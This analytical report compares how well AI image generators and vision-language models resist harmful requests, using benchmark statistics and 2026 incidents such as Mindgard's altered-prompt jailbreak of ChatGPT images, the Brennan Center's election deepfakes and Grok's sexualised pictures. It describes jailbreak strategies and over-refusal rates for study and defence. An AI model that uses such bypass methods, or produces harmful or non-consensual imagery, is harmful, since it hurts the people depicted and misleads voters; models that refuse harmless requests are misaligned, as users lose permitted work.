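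How easy the services are to trick depends on who is trying. Someone who types a few explicit requests into GPT-Image-2 will almost certainly fail. A team with an automated program that can generate several thousand images can get prohibited images from all three services, and may need far fewer attempts for hate or self-injury. Headlines about researchers "cracking" the filters can be accurate about such teams but mislead readers about what an ordinary user can do.

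### Setting these rates beside rates for text

The RISE rates don't show that image guardrails are stronger than text guardrails, even though GPT-Image-2, for example, let through nudity with only 3.3% of prompts, while Appen's raters found some harm in 17.7% of their ratings of GPT-5's answers to text-only prompts. White Circle counted only explicit violations, whereas Appen counted even negligible harm, which makes White Circle's rate lower by comparison. But White Circle also gave each prompt three tries and let its program learn from thousands of earlier attempts, both of which raise its rate. Appen sent each prompt once and didn't adapt its prompts to the model's answers. Nobody has measured how much these differences affect the rates.

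The harms don't match either, because many text chatbots are allowed to describe nudity. Hate would be a better comparison because people can express it in both text and images, but the labellers agreed least about it.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) comes closer to a common standard, since it evaluates seven models on language, vision-language and image generation tasks under a single protocol. It found that GPT-5.2 gave safe answers to 97.24% of attacks that combined text and images, while Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro produced safe results for only 52% of the prompts in an image benchmark. Even under a shared protocol, much of this gap could come from the developer or the choice of requests rather than from weaker protection of image output, since Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that answers in text, was safe only about 60% of the time on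 one of the attack sets.

A text test as strict as White Circle's would give an attack program the same number of attempts against a chatbot, allow three answers per prompt, and have people confirm every clear violation. It would also have to test for a harm that both text and images can convey, such as usable instructions for making a dangerous substance.

OpenAI has made one such comparison, though only for a filter. It tested the safety monitor for Images 2.0 on 772 pictures containing hazardous biological information and reports that the monitor's precision and recall were comparable to those of its filters for similar text. OpenAI doesn't give the figures, and the test doesn't show how often either kind of request gets past the whole system. But the result suggests that a filter built for that purpose can recognise dangerous information about as well in a picture as in text.

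## Public tests and failures of image generators in 2026

Three public episodes in 2026 led to similar headlines about AI image generators but had different causes. In June, ChatGPT's guardrails failed when security researchers got it to make violent and sexualised pictures that OpenAI's rules prohibit. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, got fake election pictures from six generators, some of which had guardrails that worked inconsistently. Early in the year, xAI's Grok made sexualised pictures of people in response to plain requests, which suggests that its rules were permissive more than that its guardrails were circumvented. No one ran a matched test in any of the three cases to see whether the same company's chatbot would have done the same harm in writing.

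### Telling a failure from a policy

An image generator may produce a picture because the company prohibits that kind of picture but its guardrails missed it, because the company prohibits it but built no guardrails against it, or because the company allows it. The user sees the same result in all three cases, so telling them apart requires checking the company's written rules, whether the product ever refuses the same request, and what the company changes after a complaint.

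Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* shows how much the rules on depicting public figures vary between generators. The Tow Center, a journalism research group, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. Grok's approach was "anything goes", while OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restricted. OpenAI's 4o image generator in ChatGPT allowed about half of the figures. The difference between the two OpenAI products probably reflects the rules the company chose for each, since both are likely able to draw a person in a crowd. Grok would score very badly on a benchmark that counted every protest picture as a successful attack, even if xAI had never tried to prevent such pictures.

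### Violent pictures from a harmless-looking request

*ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report republished by Graphic Online, describes findings by the British security company Mindgard. Its researchers slightly altered a popular prompt for making funny pictures. The altered prompt did not mention violent or sexual content or specify a subject. The BBC withheld the wording.

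ChatGPT responded with pictures that included a man with a large head injury, a dead young woman covered in blood, and a frightened woman tied up and gagged. Others showed nudity. All the people were AI-generated adults.

OpenAI's document on how ChatGPT should behave rules out erotica, depictions of non-consensual sexual activities and extreme gore, except in contexts such as news, history and art. Its usage policies also prohibit sexual violence. OpenAI told the BBC that it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", which suggests that it saw the results as a failure. It did not argue that the gory pictures counted as art.

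The request described nothing prohibited, so even a perfect prompt filter would have let it through. The system added the violence later, while turning the request into a picture. If the chat model first wrote a fuller description for the image generator, a check on that description might have caught the violence, but if the image generator added it, only a check on the finished picture could have caught it.

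The BBC's report doesn't establish which of these happened. ChatGPT gave two of the pictures the titles "Grim crime scene aftermath" and "abandoned in fear and restraint", so some part of the system described the content in words. A text filter could have checked the titles if ChatGPT wrote them before generating the pictures. If it wrote them afterwards, the system showed the pictures despite being able to describe what was wrong with them.

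A harmless-looking prompt gets past the prompt check, leaving only the picture check to catch a violation. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the picture check alone missed about three times as many violating pictures as both checks together, though those pictures came from openly provocative prompts.

When a request leaves the subject open, an image generator still has to draw something, and its choice depends on what it learned in training. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, therefore went too far in saying that the model produced the images of "its own volition". Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, believes the pictures reflect the training data. Schramowski and colleagues had also linked unrequested nudity in Stable Diffusion's pictures to training data. But training data can't be the whole explanation, because the original prompt was known for funny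 pictures and a small change to it produced gore. The new wording must have influenced the output, even though it named nothing prohibited.

### OpenAI's fix and the model involved

Mindgard first alerted OpenAI in May and got only an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but say they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it, but the researchers said the prompt still produced concerning pictures with more small changes.

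The statement about "this type of prompt" may explain why the fix didn't hold. The BBC understood that OpenAI was also adding protections to discourage the model from generating images in response to the prompt. Both measures depend on recognising a request that looks innocent, which people can word in many ways. A better check on the finished picture would not depend on the wording, but it would probably also block more legitimate pictures, such as stills for a crime drama.

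News reports differ on which model was responsible. The BBC and The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) named GPT-5.4 and called it the latest public version of ChatGPT. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* refers to a "GPT-5.4 image generation system". But OpenAI had released a separate image model, Images 2.0, on April 21, a few weeks before Mindgard's alert. GPT-5.4 most likely handled the conversation while Images 2.0 drew the pictures, though none of the news reports confirms this. If so, the reports named only the model that could have refused in words, and Images 2.0 produced the gore.

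CybersecAsia also dates the disclosures to January, while the BBC dates them to May. CybersecAsia probably mixed up two findings. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier problem that let users make sexualised images of fictitious and real people. Mindgard reported it to OpenAI on January 28 and published it on February 19. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem as well, but in June the researchers showed the BBC a new picture they had made by another method.

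In July, Mindgard told Axios that the prompt also worked on Grok. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), the results were more stylised than ChatGPT's. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because if one try in twenty works, ten tries will all fail about 60% of the time. Neither news report gives the number of attempts, so Mindgard's findings show that the failure is possible on both products but not how often it happens.

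Nobody appears to have tested whether ChatGPT would write something equally violent if given an equally vague request. Researchers could ask for a short story and have people judge both the story and the picture by OpenAI's rules on gore and sexual violence. Even then, part of any difference might come from stricter standards for pictures, since murder victims are common in crime fiction.

### What the Brennan Center tested

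The Brennan Center's study, which ran from February to August 2026, began with text. The researchers used the biographies and social media posts of election deniers to write questions containing false claims, such as that voting machines were rigged (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). They put these questions to six chatbots and pressed any chatbot that disagreed. All six consistently rejected the claims.

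The details were less reliable. The study found that half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, as quoted in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the study's co-author Lawrence Norden. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker would not rig an election, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

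The researchers then tried to make false evidence for the same conspiracy theories. All the chatbots they asked helped with how to make it convincing. When asked for a hundred prompts to generate it, most refused, describing the task as spreading disinformation. Grok warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest, but wrote the prompts.

Every image tool produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden told Hendrix that the tools often added details nobody had requested, such as government seals and real officials, which made the fakes more believable.

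### What changed by October

In October, the Brennan Center repeated the image tests on six generators. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) reports that one company had improved significantly, two had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the others had changed little.

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
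| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | Made more realistic fakes with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Made fakes, but refused to draw a fake executive order on mail voting | Drew the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Little change |

Only OpenAI improved. In the spring, ChatGPT's slower "thinking" mode would make a fake Homeland Security memo only if it could label the memo as fictional, but the faster mode removed the label on request. By October, the faster mode drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused to make it. The improvement may have come from Images 2.5, which OpenAI released with added safeguards on September 8, or from a change to the chat model or the instructions it receives.

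The title of *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) overstates the October results. The paper describes only Meta AI as accepting a request it had previously refused, and gives only one example. If Meta AI refused that prompt half the time in both months, a refusal in April followed by a picture in October would happen by chance one time in four. Repeating the prompt many times in each round would have shown whether Meta AI's behaviour had changed.

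Gemini's changes affected the images it produced more than the requests it accepted. Removing a visible watermark makes a fake more likely to deceive people, but a watermark only labels a picture and doesn't stop it from being made. The remaining invisible watermark helps only if people have a tool that reads it. After a California law on labelling AI-generated images took effect in August, Gemini was the only chatbot tested that used such hidden information to improve its answers about whether a picture was AI-generated, according to Norden. Most chatbots had failed to recognise even fakes they had made themselves.

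### Why the election fakes got through

ChatGPT's realistic fakes look like guardrail failures. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT refused a request for a picture of someone stuffing a ballot drop box because the picture might promote or depict election fraud, so OpenAI had a guardrail against such requests two years before the Brennan Center's test. The difference between ChatGPT's two modes in the spring also suggests uneven enforcement, since it would be odd for OpenAI to prohibit a fake memo in one mode and deliberately allow it in the other.

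Grok may have had no rule against election disinformation, so its behaviour looks more like a missing guardrail than a failed one. It told the researchers that election disinformation "isn't listed in disallowed activities". A chatbot's statement about its own rules is weak evidence, but Norden pointed out that xAI had published Grok's instructions and that their list of prohibited activities did not include election disinformation. In a later run, Grok no longer gave this reason but still wrote the prompts.

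The evidence on Meta AI is harder to interpret. It refused to make the fake executive order in April but produced a picture in October. Meta may have relaxed a rule, a guardrail may have become less effective, or Meta AI's responses may vary. According to EconoTimes, Meta's election plan emphasises labelling AI-generated material, but its summary doesn't make clear whether Meta also prohibits people from making election fakes.

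When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway, another image tool, drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The published accounts don't establish whether Runway intended the substitution as a guardrail. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to change the mail back to ballots, which it did. Each company saw only part of the process. *UniSAFE* found a similar problem with edits inside a single product.

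### Whether the chatbots would have written the same lies

Ahmed concludes that companies have already dealt with election disinformation in text and now need to do the same for images. The Brennan Center's tests support the claim about images better than the claim about text. They measured whether chatbots would reject false claims and whether image tools would refuse to help deceive people. A chatbot with accurate information can reject a false claim even if it has no guardrail against writing propaganda.

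The published accounts don't describe a matched test, in which testers would ask each company's chatbot for the wording of the fake memo, or for a false news story about the raid, and then ask its image tool for the picture. The closest evidence is that most chatbots refused to write the hundred prompts, since they were refusing to help with deception in text. But the same chatbots had just given advice on making the deception convincing, so their text guardrails were far from complete.

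There is also evidence that ChatGPT would write fabricated news under some circumstances. According to Ahmed, OpenAI reported in October that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 false stories under the names of seven invented reporters. The operatives had used ChatGPT to create the reporters' identities and write the articles. OpenAI caught them by investigating the operation, after ChatGPT had already written the text. The case doesn't show how often ChatGPT refuses such requests, since the operatives may have made many unsuccessful ones or hidden their purpose.

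*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) doesn't compare multimodal and text-only guardrails, because it tested only the quality of text answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 answers, 400 from each of six developers' chatbots. For every state it covered, it asked 15 ordinary questions about voting and five adversarial ones about past controversies or disputed claims.

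### Sexualised pictures made with Grok

The Grok pictures from early 2026 took much less ingenuity to produce. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports that in a first round of tests by Reuters, Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%). Five days after first asking for comment, Reuters tried another 43 prompts and got sexualised pictures from 29 (67%). Grok made these pictures even when the reporters told it that the people shown had not consented.

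Reuters could not determine whether the lower rate came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. With so few prompts, chance could plausibly explain a 14-point drop. xAI and X, the social network on which Grok operates, did not answer questions about what they had changed between the rounds.

The news agency's tests measured how readily Grok complied, not how many images people made with it. Malwarebytes cites data on actual use from the nonprofit AI Forensics, which collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 images. AI Forensics classified 53% of the images (about 10,600) as explicit, a category that may include pictures without full nudity. It also reported that 81% showed women and 2% showed children, or about 8,600 and 210 images if both percentages refer to the explicit group. Because these images are only a sample, the data don't establish how many images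 people made with Grok in total.

AI Forensics sent some of the material to French regulators so they could determine whether it was child sexual abuse material. Axios reported in July that an ongoing lawsuit accused Grok of creating such material without the consent of the people depicted. Neither the referral nor the lawsuit is an official finding about what Grok produced or why.

### A permissive product

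Reuters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce images and typically warned against making non-consensual content. Other companies' guardrails could therefore recognise these requests, so the weakness was not inherent to image generation.

In Grok's terms of service, quoted by Axios, xAI warns that suggestive or coarse input may lead to responses involving "sexual situations, or violence". xAI therefore expected some sexual output and did not treat all of it as a failure. But a general warning about sexual content does not permit users to sexualise a real person without consent. If xAI did prohibit that, its guardrails failed to block most of the plain requests in both rounds, including some that mentioned the lack of consent. The evidence best fits a permissive policy on sexual content with little effective protection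 for the people in the pictures.

Grok produced no full nudity or explicit sex acts in Reuters's tests, but Reuters had not requested any, so the tests don't show whether a filter would have blocked them. By July, Grok was refusing Axios's attempts with Mindgard's prompt, so it had at least some protection against graphic images by then. These refusals don't show when xAI added the protection or whether it also covers sexualised pictures of real people.

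Mindgard's January report to OpenAI showed that ChatGPT could also produce sexualised pictures of real people. Mindgard had to circumvent OpenAI's guardrails to get them, whereas Grok usually complied when someone just asked. Many more people can misuse a product when they only have to ask, though a picture from either one could do the same damage to the person it shows.

Nobody appears to have tested whether Grok would write a sexual description of the same people. The rival products' refusals allow a comparison between companies, but not between text and images. Grok complied with election prompts that most other chatbots refused, which suggests that its text guardrails may also be looser than its competitors', at least on that subject. If they are just as loose on sexual content, the Grok pictures are better evidence of xAI's choices than of any special weakness of images.

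## What the cases share, where they differ and which explanations they support

Only four of the seven cases compare multimodal guardrails with text-only ones, and only two compare them on the same harm. Both concern harmful requests that arrive with images, or the training that lets a model take images. No case makes a same-harm comparison for harmful output.

| Case | Comparison | Same harm sought? | Result | Main weakness |
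|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen's red-team tests | The same requests with and without an image, to four newer models | Yes, in most pairs | Attack success rate (ASR) of 24.4% with an image, 26.0% without | Any rating above "not at all harmful" counts as success |
| Visual training of Llama 2 Chat | One model before and after it learned to take images | Yes, for typed requests | ASR for typed requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4% | One old and unusually cautious open model |
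| *UniSAFE* | Requests for images and for text, to two commercial products | No | GPT-5: 30.4% for images, 8.1% for text. Gemini 2.5: 48.3% and 33.0% | Automated judges rated text as safer than people did |
| Uni-SafeBench | Requests for images and for text, to eight open unified models | No | Four models safer with pictures, four with text | Failure to draw counts as safety |
| Stand-alone image models | None with text | – | 34.5% to 89.2% of pictures harmful, depending on the category | Only 50 pictures per model and category |
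| Commercial image generators (RISE) | None with text | – | Nudity with 3.3% to 13.3% of prompts, other harms with up to 47.0% | Few human labels for some harms |
| Public failures in 2026 | None with text | – | No measurable gap | Few attempts and unclear company rules |

The pilot by Xie and colleagues comes closest to filling the hole, but it measured only compliance.

Six explanations could account for the gaps in the table. They can be true together, but they predict different things.

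### Safety training covers text better

The best-known explanation, mismatched generalization, comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) and predates most multimodal chatbots. A model learns its abilities from much larger and more varied data than its developer uses for safety training, so it has abilities that safety training never covered. When a harmful request relies on one of them, the model can understand and follow the request but has never learned to refuse requests of that kind.

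They tested the idea on text, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests and Claude v1.3 with none. When the researchers encoded the same requests in a form that both models could read but safety training had probably not included, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, mostly because it couldn't read them. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt conclude that larger models won't solve the problem, since each new ability needs its own safety training, and they argue that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model itself.

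The paper also describes "competing objectives", in which training to follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse. That conflict exists in every medium, so it doesn't predict that guardrails will be weaker for images than for text.

The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) extended both ideas to multimodal models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalization from attacks that a model resists individually but not when they are combined.

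Mismatched generalization predicts that, for images, refusals fail mainly when the harm is in the picture and that safety training with pictures closes the gap. Uni-SafeBench includes some questions in which both the text and the picture are harmful, and others in which only the picture is. The table shows the share of safe answers.

| Model | Harmful text and picture | Harmful picture only |
|---|---|---|
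| JanusFlow | 50.5% | 19.3% |
| Emu3 | 53.8% | 22.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 63.1% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL, base version | 68.1% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL, chat version | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.9% | 92.1% |

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* concludes that harmful text triggers leftover safety behavior more effectively than harmful pictures do. That is true of the first four models in the table, but the last three do slightly better when only the picture is harmful.

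The two versions of DeepSeek-VL are the most informative pair because they answered the same questions. The chat version, which had safety training, gave safe answers 50 percentage points more often when only the picture was harmful and 13 points more often when both the picture and the text were. This fits the prediction that training can close the gap. The base version's large gap fits the training explanation less well, because that version had no safety training that could have favoured text. Its occasional refusals may come from text it saw in ordinary training.

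The explanation doesn't predict the result of Appen's first test. Van Doren and Ford estimated a 22.2% chance of success for scenarios that paired harmful words with a harmless picture, compared with 16.6% for those with a harmful picture and 15.7% for those with words inside a picture. The comparison is loose because each group contained different scenarios, but it gives no sign that the four models' refusals were limited to typed words.

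Mismatched generalization is therefore a good explanation for the older open models and for Derner and Batistič's finding that pictures of text worked best in languages with little training data. It also implies that images are just one more kind of input that developers may or may not have covered.

### Images disturb refusals

In most current models, what an image contains seems to matter more than its presence. A blank image raised the attack success rate in Pixtral 12B and LLaVA-1.5, but it made three of four commercial models refuse more. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, found that plain harmful requests rarely succeeded against most of the models they tested, with or without an unrelated harmless image, while images made for an attack raised success substantially.

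*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this explanation with a defence that requires no retraining. A developer can put a safety reminder in front of each prompt, but the reminder's influence is unstable while the model writes its answer. GuardAlign redirects the model's attention so that the reminder keeps its effect. It also compares patches of the image with descriptions of unsafe content to find the dangerous part. Across six models, it reduced unsafe answers by up to 39% on one benchmark, while accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures rose from 78.51% to 79.21%.

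The 39% covers the strengthened reminder and the patch detector together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. A gain from the reminder would suggest that images had been weakening its effect, whereas the patch detector addresses harm that the model fails to detect.

*Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B to reason, answer, check its answer against a written safety policy and then revise it. On one benchmark, the first answers tended to be unsafe and the revised ones complied with the policy. The model had the image throughout, so the image evidently didn't prevent it from recognising the harm. This suggests that the model fails to act on harm it recognises, rather than failing to see it, unless the new training taught it to recognise the harm. On MM-SafetyBench, the first answers were already safe and the revision mainly added warnings, so some of the extra work brought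 little benefit.

### Image generators cannot refuse

A generator with no way to refuse should return a picture for every request, as the open models in Uni-SafeBench did. But the lack of refusals doesn't determine how much harmful content reaches users. Most of those pictures were safe, apparently in large part because the models drew badly, and commercial services rely on filters to block much of what a text model would refuse.

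A better test is to have the model plan an image in text before generating it. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) reports that this consistently lowered the attack success rate against unified models, partly because the plans described milder scenes, but that attackers could easily defeat this protection. The models received only an instruction to plan, so the improvement came from behavior they already had.

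OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 supports the same conclusion. Before filtering, 22.0% of the pictures broke the rules in the ordinary mode, while the published rates imply that about 6% (0.8 / 12.5) did in the mode that reasons before it draws. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning mode produced more than twice as many pictures from the same prompts, and the figures don't show how that mode treated harmless requests.

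In both tests, much of the benefit came from turning a harmful request into a milder picture. Many image generators may therefore lack a stage at which their text training can influence the picture, even without a refusal.

That stage inherits the limits of the text training. After Aerni and colleagues trained copies of Janus-Pro to decline certain picture requests, only one ever declined when the request used a rare expression for the same thing. The training had given the copies a way to refuse, but mismatched generalization kept the others from using it when the wording was rare.

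Two other defences work during image generation. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, object that most safeguards act before or after generation and often give the user a refusal instead of a safe picture. Their method repaints unsafe parts of an unfinished picture and accepts a repair only if the picture then complies better with the rules without losing quality or the meaning of the prompt.

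*InGuard* (2026) rates the prompt's risk from the text encoder's output, changes that output if the prompt is risky, and checks an early estimate of the finished picture. On five open models, its safety rate was 97.9% to 98.8%, at least as good as that of a guardrail outside the model, and it disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less.

InGuard didn't change the image models' weights or train them to refuse, so a generator can be safe without being able to refuse. But its tests don't cover hate or privacy, where harm is harder to recognise.

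### Filters check the parts and miss the combination

If filters check the words and the picture separately, they should fail most often when each looks harmless alone but the two are harmful together. UniSAFE found this pattern in GPT-5 but not in the open models, which probably couldn't follow such requests.

Uni-SafeBench shows the same split in text answers. Gemini refused 64.5% of harmful questions about harmless pictures but only 13.1% of questions that became harmful through the combination of text and picture. The share of its answers that were unsafe in context rose from 2.2% to 8.0%, while Janus-Pro's fell from 53.3% to 18.5%. Combinations seem to weaken good guardrails, while a model with poor ones gives more unsafe answers when the request is openly harmful. Since these answers were text, the weakness isn't confined to image generators, although tools that edit and combine pictures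 give users more ways to exploit it.

Several defences add a model that can look at both words and pictures, but they don't all judge them together:

- *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives a vision-language model the prompt and the resulting picture. The model either keeps the prompt or rewrites it to produce a safer picture. Its instructions demand zero tolerance for questionable content, which probably means changing many harmless requests.
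- *SPOT* (2026) has a language model replace a risky prompt with a similar but safer one, and leaves safe prompts alone. A vision-language model then checks the finished picture.
- *SafeEditor* (2025) has a unified model describe the finished picture, assess it against a written policy and edit it. The operator can change the policy to suit the setting.
- *ShieldCLIP* (2026) trains on pairs of text and pictures, with different objectives depending on which half is unsafe. Because it labels the halves separately, a pair that is harmful only in combination would apparently count as safe.

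Only the first of these designs clearly matches the explanation. Researchers could test the explanation by using one model both as a joint checker and as two separate checkers on the same requests, then comparing what each setup missed and how many harmless requests it blocked. Uni-SafeBench indicates the possible gain from joint checking. About 60% of Gemini's harmful edits looked harmless to the judge when it was not given the request, so a checker that saw only the finished picture would have let them through.

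### Harm in images is harder to judge

Uni-SafeBench's judge agreed with people on 97.6% of answers to typed requests, 92.3% of generated pictures, and 90.1% of text answers to questions in which both the text and the picture were harmful. These figures only partly support the idea that pictures are harder to judge, because the lowest agreement was for text answers.

Replacing the judge with a larger one produced a similar pattern. The two judges agreed on 95.3% of answers to typed requests, 88.6% of edited pictures and 82.4% of answers to the doubly harmful questions. Judging seems to be harder whenever the judge has to consider a picture, even if the output is text.

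People also disagree about whether text is harmful. Ford and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 for Appen's raters, who judged only written answers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That figure is low partly because most answers were harmless, which makes agreement by chance more likely. White Circle's labellers scored about the same on a related measure for nudity in pictures, so the two results don't show that nudity in a picture is harder to judge than harm in text. The labellers agreed much less about violence, self-harm and hate in pictures, which gives more support to the explanation that pictures are harder to judge.

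The accuracy of automated judges also varies with the type of harm. On pictures from DALL·E 3, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that Gemini caught 70% of explicit nudity but only 37% of explicit suicide content. When it flagged a picture for hate, it was right 47% of the time. A filter with similar errors would miss many harmful pictures in some categories and block many acceptable ones in others.

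Training data can pass these errors on. ShieldCLIP labels its pictures with the nudity detector NudeNet and another classifier, treating a picture as unsafe if either flags it. In White Circle's tests on pictures from four image models, NudeNet never found more than 24% of the nudity. ShieldCLIP's pictures come from generators without the usual restrictions, though, so they are probably more explicit and easier to label.

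A filter that misses harmful pictures makes a product less safe, while a judge that misses them in a researcher's test makes the product look safer than it is. In UniSAFE, the judges were too lenient on text, so using human ratings narrowed the gap.

### Companies accept risk to avoid blocking harmless pictures

Blocking more harmful pictures usually means blocking more harmless ones. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off with 1,800 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 1,785 harmful counterparts. A response to a harmful prompt counted as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three vision-language models judged the picture harmless.

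| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an output filter | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Safety and over-refusal had a rank correlation of 0.898 across systems and broad categories of harm. The refusal rates for harmless prompts are higher than ordinary users would see, because the researchers kept only prompts that another model tended to refuse.

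Stricter protection can also block more harmless prompts, as the two versions of DALL·E 3 show. The ChatGPT version gave safe responses 15 percentage points more often than the API version, but it also refused harmless prompts 33 points more often. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both but set a stricter policy for the general public. OpenAI found a similar tradeoff when it added the chat model's refusals to the filters around GPT-4o's image generator.

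Companies therefore have a reason to tolerate some harmful images. But this would explain why images are less protected than text only if companies tolerated more risk in images than in text, and OVERT didn't test text. If anything, OpenAI seems to have been especially cautious about images in ChatGPT, which refused half of a set of harmless prompts.

GPT-5 may be a better example. In Appen's tests, generic refusals almost disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5, while the attack success rate with an image more than doubled. Trying to reduce over-refusal might well produce that result, but we can't tell from the tests what OpenAI's reasons were.

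The trade-off also isn't fixed. In the category of illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74.0% of harmless prompts and 67.0% of harmful ones, while FLUX1.1 Pro refused 72.5% of harmless prompts and 58.4% of harmful ones. Filters like these could block more harmful prompts while refusing fewer harmless ones. InGuard's result also suggests this, since it matched an outside guardrail's safety while disturbing fewer harmless requests. Rewording prompts is a less promising remedy. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword the harmless prompts about illegal activities, refusals fell in all three systems they tested, but only 44.0% of the new prompts kept the original meaning.

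### Where the cases disagree

#### Commercial and open vision-language models

Images strongly affected refusals in several older open models but had almost no effect on average in the newer ones Appen tested. Much of the difference probably comes from safety training, since training on image-text safety examples stopped nearly all attacks with images on the model built from Llama 2 Chat.

The wider literature can make multimodal guardrails sound weaker than these tests suggest, because much of it is about other problems. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, only 21 cover attacks on safety training. Most of the others cover attacks meant to make a model give wrong answers, control its behaviour or corrupt its training.

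Pixtral 12B is harder to explain, since a blank image made attacks on it far more successful but Appen's images didn't. One passage of the February paper conflicts with the other Appen figures, but it is probably a mistake. In it, Ford and colleagues give Pixtral 72% with an image and 63% without, which would agree better with the blank-image test. They give GPT-4o 6.7% with an image and 4.3% without, where the other Appen figures are 8.4% and 30.1%. If the passage were right, images would have helped attackers against three of the four older models. But its figures don't fit the overall averages given beside them or the changes between generations reported later in the paper, and the other set comes much closer to both.

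#### Open and commercial image generators

In Uni-SafeBench, Gemini's pictures were about as safe as the open models' pictures were on average. In OVERT, every commercial system was far safer than Stable Diffusion 3.5. Part of the difference between these results comes from the open models, because those in Uni-SafeBench often failed to draw what the user wanted, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually succeeded. OVERT's prompts were also plainly harmful, which makes them easier for a prompt filter to catch.

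In OVERT, the commercial systems' safety advantage depended heavily on the type of harm. For sexual content, at least 99.5% of the commercial systems' responses were safe, compared with 39.7% of Stable Diffusion's. For copyright violations, the figures were 18.0% for FLUX1.1 Pro and 4.5% for Stable Diffusion. Some of these differences reflect what each company chose to block, since its rules may permit pictures that OVERT counts as harmful.

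#### Benchmark rates and human-verified rates

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares the thresholds that red-teaming studies use. One judge counts an answer as a success if it scores at least 3 out of 5 for harm, while the strictest convention counts only the highest score. Appen's rule is looser than either. Under the strictest convention, GPT-5's attack success rate in the February paper would fall from 27% to 1.4%.

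Stricter human checks also explain part of the gap between UniSAFE's 26.4% for direct image requests to GPT-5 and RISE's 3.3% for nudity from GPT-Image-2. The type of harm matters too, since RISE's estimates were 19.1% for graphic violence and 31.0% for hate, close to UniSAFE's average. These figures are similar partly by coincidence, because RISE defined success more strictly but searched for prompts that worked, and UniSAFE tested an older OpenAI product.
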